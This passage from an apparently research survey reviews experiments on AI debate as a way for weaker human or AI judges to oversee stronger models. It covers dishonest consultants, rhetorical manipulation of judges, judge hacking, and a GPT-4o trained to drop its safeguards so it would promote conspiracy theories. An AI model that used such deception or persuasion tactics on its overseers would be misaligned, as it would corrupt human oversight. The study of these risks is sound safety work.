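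Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some of the official answers were arguable. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies. Judges believed the lone consultant 40% of the time when the consultant was lying. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate would have had every reason to quote that evidence.

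The comparison was not perfectly fair, because the team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it started collecting debates. By then, the participants had a lot of practice judging debates and almost none judging consultancies. The set of participants had also changed. The difference is still statistically significant after adjusting for who was judging, but only barely (*p* = 0.049).

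When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a dishonest consultant, GPT-4 fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people, and it often repeated quotations it had already used. Consultancy looks safer than it is when the consultant is bad at deceiving, so a comparison between the two protocols depends on how well the debaters can deceive.

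Khan and colleagues used more persuasive AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade. Debates lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and answers scored 60%, but on a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is only approximate. People who can read the story score at least 89% on questions like these, so judges came close to that level after debates.

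AI judges scored lower than people in all three conditions, with 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% alone. Debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for AI judges as for people, mainly because consultancy helped the AI judges so little.

The two studies differ on how far to trust a confident judge. In both, judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that their judges were too cautious. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could use such a filter to keep unreliable verdicts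 out of training, but not if the judges are overconfident.

### Why the later results were better

| Study | What the judge sees of the story | What the comparison group gets | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | The same story and quotations, without arguments | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | The same story and quotations, without arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
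| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only the quotations | One consultant, wrong half the time | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Only the quotations | One consultant, wrong half the time | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Only the quotations | One consultant, wrong half the time | 76% | 54% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a gain from debate and Parrish and colleagues did not. In Michael's study, debates could always go on for another round, so a liar never knew when it was safe to lie. Judges could also ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges who can skim the story may pay little attention to the arguments.

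Later evidence does not favour the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions during the debate or only read the finished transcript. Their debates also had a fixed number of rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge was equally accurate after one round and after two. People may benefit more than AI models from a longer exchange, but none of these experiments shows that they do.

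A more convincing explanation is that the later studies had a wider knowledge gap and used a different comparison group. Parrish et al. gave both groups the quotations that the two sides had chosen, so they measured only what the arguments added. Michael et al. and Khan et al. compared a debate that included quotations with a single adviser who might be hiding the decisive passage. In all of these experiments, people may have benefited from seeing evidence chosen by two opponents and gained little from the arguments around it.

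Another test by Khan and colleagues supports this reading. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Allowing any free prose made it easier for the liar to mislead the judge. Letting an opponent choose some of the quotations seems to matter more than the amount quoted. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, but their judges still did worse.

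The studies differ in other ways, including the debaters' skill and how much practice and feedback the judges had, and nobody varied these factors one at a time. A more informative experiment would hide the story from two groups of human judges, giving one group the debaters' quotations and arguments and the other only the quotations. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the competition to find evidence, and a developer could probably drop much of the argument.

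### What a hidden text makes easier

Verified quotations give the judge evidence that cannot be false, which is rare. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can provide such evidence. Without the quotation tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not find out. In the dispute over the garage bill, the driver could check the times on two pieces of paper, but many real disputes involve papers that are themselves in doubt, or thousands of papers that conflict.

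A short story also contains the answers to the questions debated about it. Human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study revealed only 3.5% of the text on average, so a few sentences were usually enough to settle a question. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a dishonest debater has little opportunity to build one when a few sentences can settle the question. They point out that some knowledge, like an experienced doctor's intuition, comes from patterns across many examples, and a debater may be unable to justify it with quotes.

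Relying on quotations doesn't always favour the honest debater. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with a quotation. In 67%, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which a more skilled debater might have avoided. On balance, though, the setting probably makes debate look better than it is, because it removes the most dangerous kind of lie, the kind the judge can't check.

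The knowledge gap is also mild, because a judge could read the story in half an hour and then know as much as the debaters. Nobody can catch up with a far more capable AI system that way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls missing information a poor proxy for missing ability, because a sophisticated lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge who cannot follow the reasoning. Carro and colleagues argue that the gap should ideally involve several abilities at once, such as knowledge, reasoning and creativity.

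Some evidence suggests that the hidden text matters. Khan and colleagues also tried debates without one, in which GPT-4 argued about exam questions and the weaker Claude 2 judged. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. Judges of debates about an obscure science-fiction story also have no opinion to defend, while those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) may already believe one side.

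### How many judgments are enough

Suppose a team wants to find out whether debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the experiment) of detecting the improvement if it is real. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

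The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 judgments per arm. Smaller effects require many more judgments, and the team would need about 1,470 per arm to distinguish 60% from 65%.

By this standard, the experiment with human debaters was small. Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% takes about 256 judgments per arm, and Michael and colleagues had 154 in one arm and 96 in the other, so they had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a real difference of ten points. Their data are compatible with any gain from almost nothing to about 21 points. Khan and colleagues also found a ten-point gain, with different debaters and judges, which makes the estimate more believable than either study would alone.

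The formula assumes independent judgments, as if a new person gave each one. If one person gives 20, they are partly repeats of the same information, because a careful judge tends to be right each time and a careless one wrong. When each arm has its own judges, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and *r* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The model that Michael and colleagues fitted to their data implies an *r* of roughly 0.05 at accuracies of 60–70%. That sounds negligible, but it adds up quickly.

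| Judgments per person | Judgments needed per arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 512 | 52 |
| 20 | 688 | 35 |
| 50 | 1,218 | 25 |
| 146 | about 2,900 | 20 |

With 17 people or fewer in each arm, no number of judgments would be enough, because the team would learn a lot about those particular people but too little about judges in general. The value of *r* is also uncertain because it was estimated from 19 participants. If it were 0.1, the team would need 1,024 judgments per arm at 20 judgments per person.

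A team can avoid much of this problem by having every judge work in both arms, as Khan and colleagues did. A judge's general skill then affects both arms equally and cancels out. Debate may still help some judges more than others, and only adding more judges can average out that difference. Reusing questions causes the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts on only 47 questions, so their result is less certain for new questions than the number of verdicts suggests.

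The supply of hidden stories is also limited, because a person who has judged one question about a story knows part of the plot and can't fairly judge another. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. Their judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. At that rate, two arms of 353 independent judgments would take about 110 hours, while two arms of 20 people, with each person giving 146 judgments, would take about 900. Recruiting more people therefore saves judging time, but each person needs training, and Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on preliminary experiments before their main test.

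## Testing how prior beliefs and rhetoric affect human judges

People asked to judge a debate about vaccines probably already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. Researchers have therefore begun to test judges who already lean towards an answer, and have also tested debaters who try to win through presentation instead of evidence.

### Separating the debate from what judges already believed

To measure what a debate adds, experimenters can ask each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it.

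The change in accuracy can still mislead. Suppose accuracy among 100 judges rises from 50% to 60%. The debate may have corrected 12 judges and misled 2, or it may have corrected 35 and misled 25. In the second case it moved people almost at random. McNemar's test separates the two by looking only at judges who changed their answer:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the number who went from wrong to right and *c* the number who went from right to wrong. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Correcting 12 and misleading 2 gives 7.1, while correcting 35 and misleading 25 gives only 1.7.

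The share of judges who start with the right answer also affects whether a debate appears to help. If a debate were so confusing that everyone ended up guessing, accuracy would move to 50%. That would look like a gain if 40% of judges had started with the right answer and a loss if 60% had. Experimenters can guard against this by recruiting roughly equal numbers of judges who start right and wrong, and by reporting the two groups separately.

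### Debates about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people from the recruitment site Prolific and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one randomly chosen side in consultancies. It could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

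Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies. These figures and the share of answers that changed are enough to calculate how many answers switched from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 15.5% | 8.6% | +6.9 points |
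| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 15.4% | 22.9% | −7.5 points |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 17.6% | 10.6% | +6.9 points |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 19.9% | 14.9% | +5.0 points |

In consultancy, a single adviser corrected judges at least as often as a debate did. Debate did better because it talked fewer judges out of a right answer, especially those with mainstream views. For these judges, the study's abstract reports a 15.2-point benefit from debate. That figure is debate's lead over consultancy, and about half of it comes from the harm consultancy did.

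For sceptics the lead was 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and a test for a difference between them was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13), so the results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more. The sceptics got about 61% of the specific claims right at the start, compared with 64% for the mainstream group, so the study provides less evidence about deeply held false beliefs than its recruitment suggests.

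The proportion of judges who started with the right answer also affects the comparison with consultancy. Advisers with the right answer persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started wrong, while advisers with the wrong answer persuaded 50.7% of those who had started right. The right answer was therefore somewhat easier to argue for, even without an opponent. But because most judges started right, wrong advisers faced 140 judges who had started right, while right advisers faced only 83 who had started wrong. If half the judges had started right and the results for each type of session had stayed the same, consultancy would have raised accuracy from 50% to about 58%, and debate to about 65%. Consultancy would then appear to help judges, though debate would still lead by seven points instead of ten.

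Judges were overconfident under both protocols. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges' stated confidence was therefore only slightly better than always saying 50% after debates, and worse after consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate's lead over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The 10-point lead was on the COVID-19 claims, so the lead on climate was probably much smaller.

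### Scientific claims that few people know about

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments about which people hold weaker beliefs, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror molecules. For each one they wrote a true and a false general view and ten pairs of specific statements. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe the false statement that the United States merely funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, rather than the true one that it banned them.

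In the experiment, 507 people each judged one session. Each arm had roughly equal numbers of judges who held the true and the false general view. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges had no verified quotations to rely on. Their disadvantage was that they knew less about these subjects than the model.

Some judges later answered a question about a different statement on the same subject, to test whether the correction carried over. Others discussed the debate, either in groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator or with two AI models that each defended one of the statements. The numbers of judges below are estimates calculated from the percentages.

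| What the judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after the session | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

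The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028), and debate corrected far more judges than it misled. But this group started unusually low, while the others began at 50–52%. Some of the gain could have come from judges who guessed wrong the first time and right the second. If every judge had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. With 92 judges, the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so this arm alone does not show that judges did better than chance after the debate.

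The people who later held a discussion also answered straight after reading a debate, so their answers provide a useful check. They improved by 11 points from a normal starting level, but the gain was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.118). When Carro and colleagues pooled them with the main debate group, accuracy after debate was 61.3%, which is above chance. The sample therefore supports a real but modest benefit from debate.

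The experiment does not establish that debate beats consultancy. Debate judges improved significantly and consultancy judges did not, but that alone is not evidence that the protocols differ. Their final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24. The planned minimum of 200 participants was enough to detect a medium-sized effect across the whole design, but detecting a ten-point difference between two arms takes several hundred judgments in each.

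The evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is weaker still. Judges who answered a related question did about as well as those who answered the question debated, but the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and their 58.4% accuracy is not significantly above chance. The authors also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Accuracy rose to 75% when judges were at least 85% confident, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, far more judgments met a similar threshold, and those judgments were more accurate.

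### What happened when AI models judged

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when the prompt gave it a human judge's background and views on COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters knew these details too. The researchers see promise in such judges for supervising frontier models.

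In debates, these personas made GPT-4o more accurate but no better at matching human verdicts. It agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 61% of claims by chance. In consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Carro and colleagues found that results varied by model. Each model judged debates with no instructions about its beliefs, and then with a prompt that gave it a belief in either the true or the false general view.

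| Judge | No planted belief, before and after debate | Planted beliefs, half of them false, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

These gains are significant only for GPT-5.2 without a planted belief, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. A much smaller open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged both debate and consultancy, did no better with debate.

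Claude's flat average accuracy with planted beliefs shows why reversals need to be counted in both directions. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the planted belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false, so it reinforced the planted belief in both cases. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one.

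Without planted beliefs, the five models in the table ended at 79–96%, far above any human group, because they probably knew most of the facts from training. The figures therefore do not show that people are better judges than models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why Khan and colleagues found large gains for AI judges that could not see the story. Planted beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if given strong reasons, so a judge that held firm may have been following instructions.

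### Whether a jury is harder to fool

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries could limit this. In Carro and colleagues' account of the argument, adding jurors with the same biases would not help.

The arithmetic supports this, but only for errors that a minority of people share. Suppose a debater relies on a misconception that 40% of people share. A single judge drawn at random falls for it 40% of the time, a majority of seven jurors 29% of the time, and a majority of 101 jurors about 2% of the time. If 60% of people share the misconception, a majority of seven jurors gets it wrong 71% of the time, and a bigger jury does even worse. A debater trained against juries would therefore look for errors that most jurors make. Juries would reduce the number of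 exploitable errors but not eliminate them, and diversity would help by making errors less widely shared.

Carro and colleagues tested this idea by combining their human judges' verdicts into group votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges. Both gains are significant.

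Voting itself contributed less than these gains suggest. Individually, the same judges went from just under 48% to about 61%, so a simple majority did more than four points worse than individual judges before the debate and about one point better after it. This pattern is expected. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. At *p* = 0.613, this gives 66.7%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 72 groups, which is too small to show whether real voters fell short of this because they shared errors.

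Discussion after the debate did not make the human groups more accurate. For AI panels, the effect depended on which models were on the panel. Seven diverse models, each with a persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, outvoted judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 92.6% before discussion to 81.9% after it in three-judge panels where most judges held the true belief.

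This fits the case for diversity, though the diverse panels differed in both their models and their personas, so either could explain the benefit. The AI panels are less informative about voting. In half of the panels, the experimenters gave most of the judges a false belief, and judges mostly kept the beliefs they were given, so majority votes were bound to be right about half the time. The diverse AI panels did not vote at all. The debaters in all these experiments defended assigned statements, whereas a test of judge hacking would let them search for claims that the jury gets wrong.

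### Rhetoric in debates about a known culprit

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can gain votes through style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge chose between them without reading the story. Each debater described the scene, made its case and replied to the other. The researchers instructed both debaters to stick to the story's facts.

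They then rewrote one side's case and reply in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring* made more of information that the judge had met early on, because people tend to adjust too little from what they hear first.
- *Fallacies* included straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- *Jargon* made the argument sound technical or legal without adding substance.
- *Verbosity* made it longer, with an extra supporting reason.

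Half of the rewritten debates favoured the side accusing the culprit and half the side accusing the innocent suspect. This separates the effect of the rhetoric from the advantage of being right. If A is the side that speaks first, the shift is

Δ = ½ [P(judge picks A when A is manipulated) − P(judge picks A when B is manipulated)].

Across 369 participants, who judged one debate each, the shift was 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. At that rate, the manipulated side would win about 59% of otherwise evenly matched debates. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. With only 80 judges planned per technique, the experiment was too small to reliably detect effects of this size or rank the techniques.

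The debates were also selected for persuasiveness. Before showing them to people, Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away; otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The figure makes more sense as a rough guide to what training might produce, because training also favours whatever sways the judge, though real training would involve far more than a few attempts.

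The experiment was unfair to debate in one respect, because the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a new straw man or translate the jargon. Such replies might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards had picked it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased, so only a debate in which the opponent can reply freely could show whether replies help.

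Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. On the scale used for the manipulations, that is a shift of 11 points towards the first speaker, about the same as the estimate for verbosity. However, the order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could just as well have arisen because two of the mysteries were easier to solve.

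Averaged over both orders, judges were right only about 52% of the time. Those who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist that directs judges to such evidence might help, but it may also be that better judges look for it without being told.

### One persuader and no opponent

Two large studies from 2026 measured how much an AI model can persuade people. Each participant talked to a single persuader with no opponent, so the studies apply more directly to consultancy than to debate.

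Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had studied the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

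The AI's advantage came from the amount of material it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

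Policy proposals have no agreed correct answers, so these results measure how far judges were influenced, not whether they made errors. They do suggest that experiments with human debaters understate how persuasive an AI debater can be. They also support strict word limits, because a judge who cannot check 37 claims may be swayed by the number of them. The runaway critic in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is a separate reason for such limits.

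In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), most of the claims did have a right answer. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. With a version of GPT-4o trained to drop its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

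Other results suggested that truth had an advantage. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting it. When the prompt told the model to use only accurate arguments, promoting a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. The gain was small partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But a lone adviser can mislead without lying. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by about 11 points, because the model picked suggestive facts and left out the context. Verified quotations would not prevent this, but an opponent could supply the missing context.

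If persuasion works about equally well in both directions, two matched debaters might leave the judge's belief unchanged. For debate to work, the honest side must gain more from the exchange than the liar does. In the closest thing to a reply in these studies, Costello and colleagues followed the GPT-4o conversations that had promoted a theory with a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started. But the researchers had just told participants that the earlier AI had misled them, whereas a judge in a real debate has to work that out from the arguments.

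## Using weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) estimate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that 976 AI-judged debates about programming problems cost $58, not counting the cost of generating the answers under debate. Khan and colleagues' human judges took about nine minutes per verdict, so 976 verdicts would have taken them about 146 hours.

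Fast judging matters most during training, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the debaters. If people took a week to produce verdicts, those verdicts would apply to an outdated version of the model. Researchers therefore often have a weaker AI model judge stronger ones.

Testing an AI judge gives developers direct evidence if they intend to use that judge in training. To stand in for a person, the model must be worse at the task than the debaters are, and arguments must help or mislead it in roughly the way they would a person. Human and AI judges responded differently in the experiments of both Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, which casts doubt on the second condition. A team can check by having people judge a random sample of the same transcripts and seeing whether their judgments rank the protocols in the same order as the model's.

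### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Most early experiments used a single reading task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions and about five million calls to AI models. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and it also served as a judge, as did three weaker models.

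In three of the nine sets, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. In these, the judge had the same information as the debaters and differed from them only in ability. The ninth set combined text with images.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answers is a harder test.

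| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden from the judge | Debate compared with answering alone, same information for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped most, judges did better when they could read the text themselves. The debaters were passing on part of the information the experimenters had withheld. In the right-hand column, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate. Kenton and colleagues put most weight on these two judges because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

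Kenton and colleagues suspect that one reason is that developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, and they suggest training models as judges. They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge had made a reasoning error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, as the theory requires.

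Consultancy looks better when the consultant can choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant had defended the answer it would have chosen. Judges were then at least as accurate overall as in debates where one debater had likewise defended its preferred answer. But they believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

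### Code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their protocol, the proposer solves a problem, and the critic, a copy of the same model, says whether the solution is correct and why. After some rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

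The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A follow-up paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 difficult mathematics questions.

Accuracy can mislead here, because the proposer is usually right. On the puzzles that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted, a judge that approved everything would have been right 60.8% of the time. They therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If the judge approves *a* right solutions, rejects *r* wrong ones and makes *e* errors, then

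macro-F1 = *a*/(2*a* + *e*) + *r*/(2*r* + *e*).

The judge that approves everything scores 0.378, while a perfect judge scores 1. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
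| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

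Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the eight rows, by between 6 and 16 points. In one of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate, so debate won only because consultancy's one-sided defence had made the judge worse. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate gained 15 to 19 points in three rows and about 5 in a fourth, made no real difference in three others, and was 5 points worse in the last.

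Debate helped mainly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. When the larger Qwen models worked on code, the judge approved a wrong solution in 16.0% of consultancies and 8.7% of debates. It rejected a correct solution about 3.5% of the time under both protocols.

A single critique was enough for the judge to reach its verdict. On the two puzzle pairings and the larger Qwen pairing on code, adding rebuttals left that verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. Rebuttals may matter more in training, where Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that an extra one helped a deliberately weakened judge.

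About half of debate's 14-point lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen models on code was due to the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. Removing these and similar instructions raised the consultancy score from 69.2 to 77.4 but barely changed the debate score, so debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points. The instructions had sometimes led the judge to invent bugs in working code. But the shorter prompt lowered all of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge returned more verdicts in an unreadable format. Researchers comparing protocols should therefore try more than one prompt.

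A few months earlier, in February 2026, the same team (Elasky and Nakasako) had found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They later blamed part of this on a programming benchmark with faulty tests, which let a critic truthfully say that a correct program would fail a test. An automated review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. They have since changed both the debate format and the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much each change affected the results.

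### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

For gpt-oss on code, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly lower than that of a judge that saw only the solution, and for the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points higher. Neither pairing gained from debate. In every pairing, including these two, models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

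The best evidence for the first condition comes from changing only the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge on code with a model as large as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but the debate score barely changed (83.3 to 83.7). The better judge had less to learn from the critic, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3.

For the second condition, a Claude model reviewed the judges' reasoning in cases where the verdict was correct. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of these cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In the pairings that gained from debate, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of these cases with a critic present.

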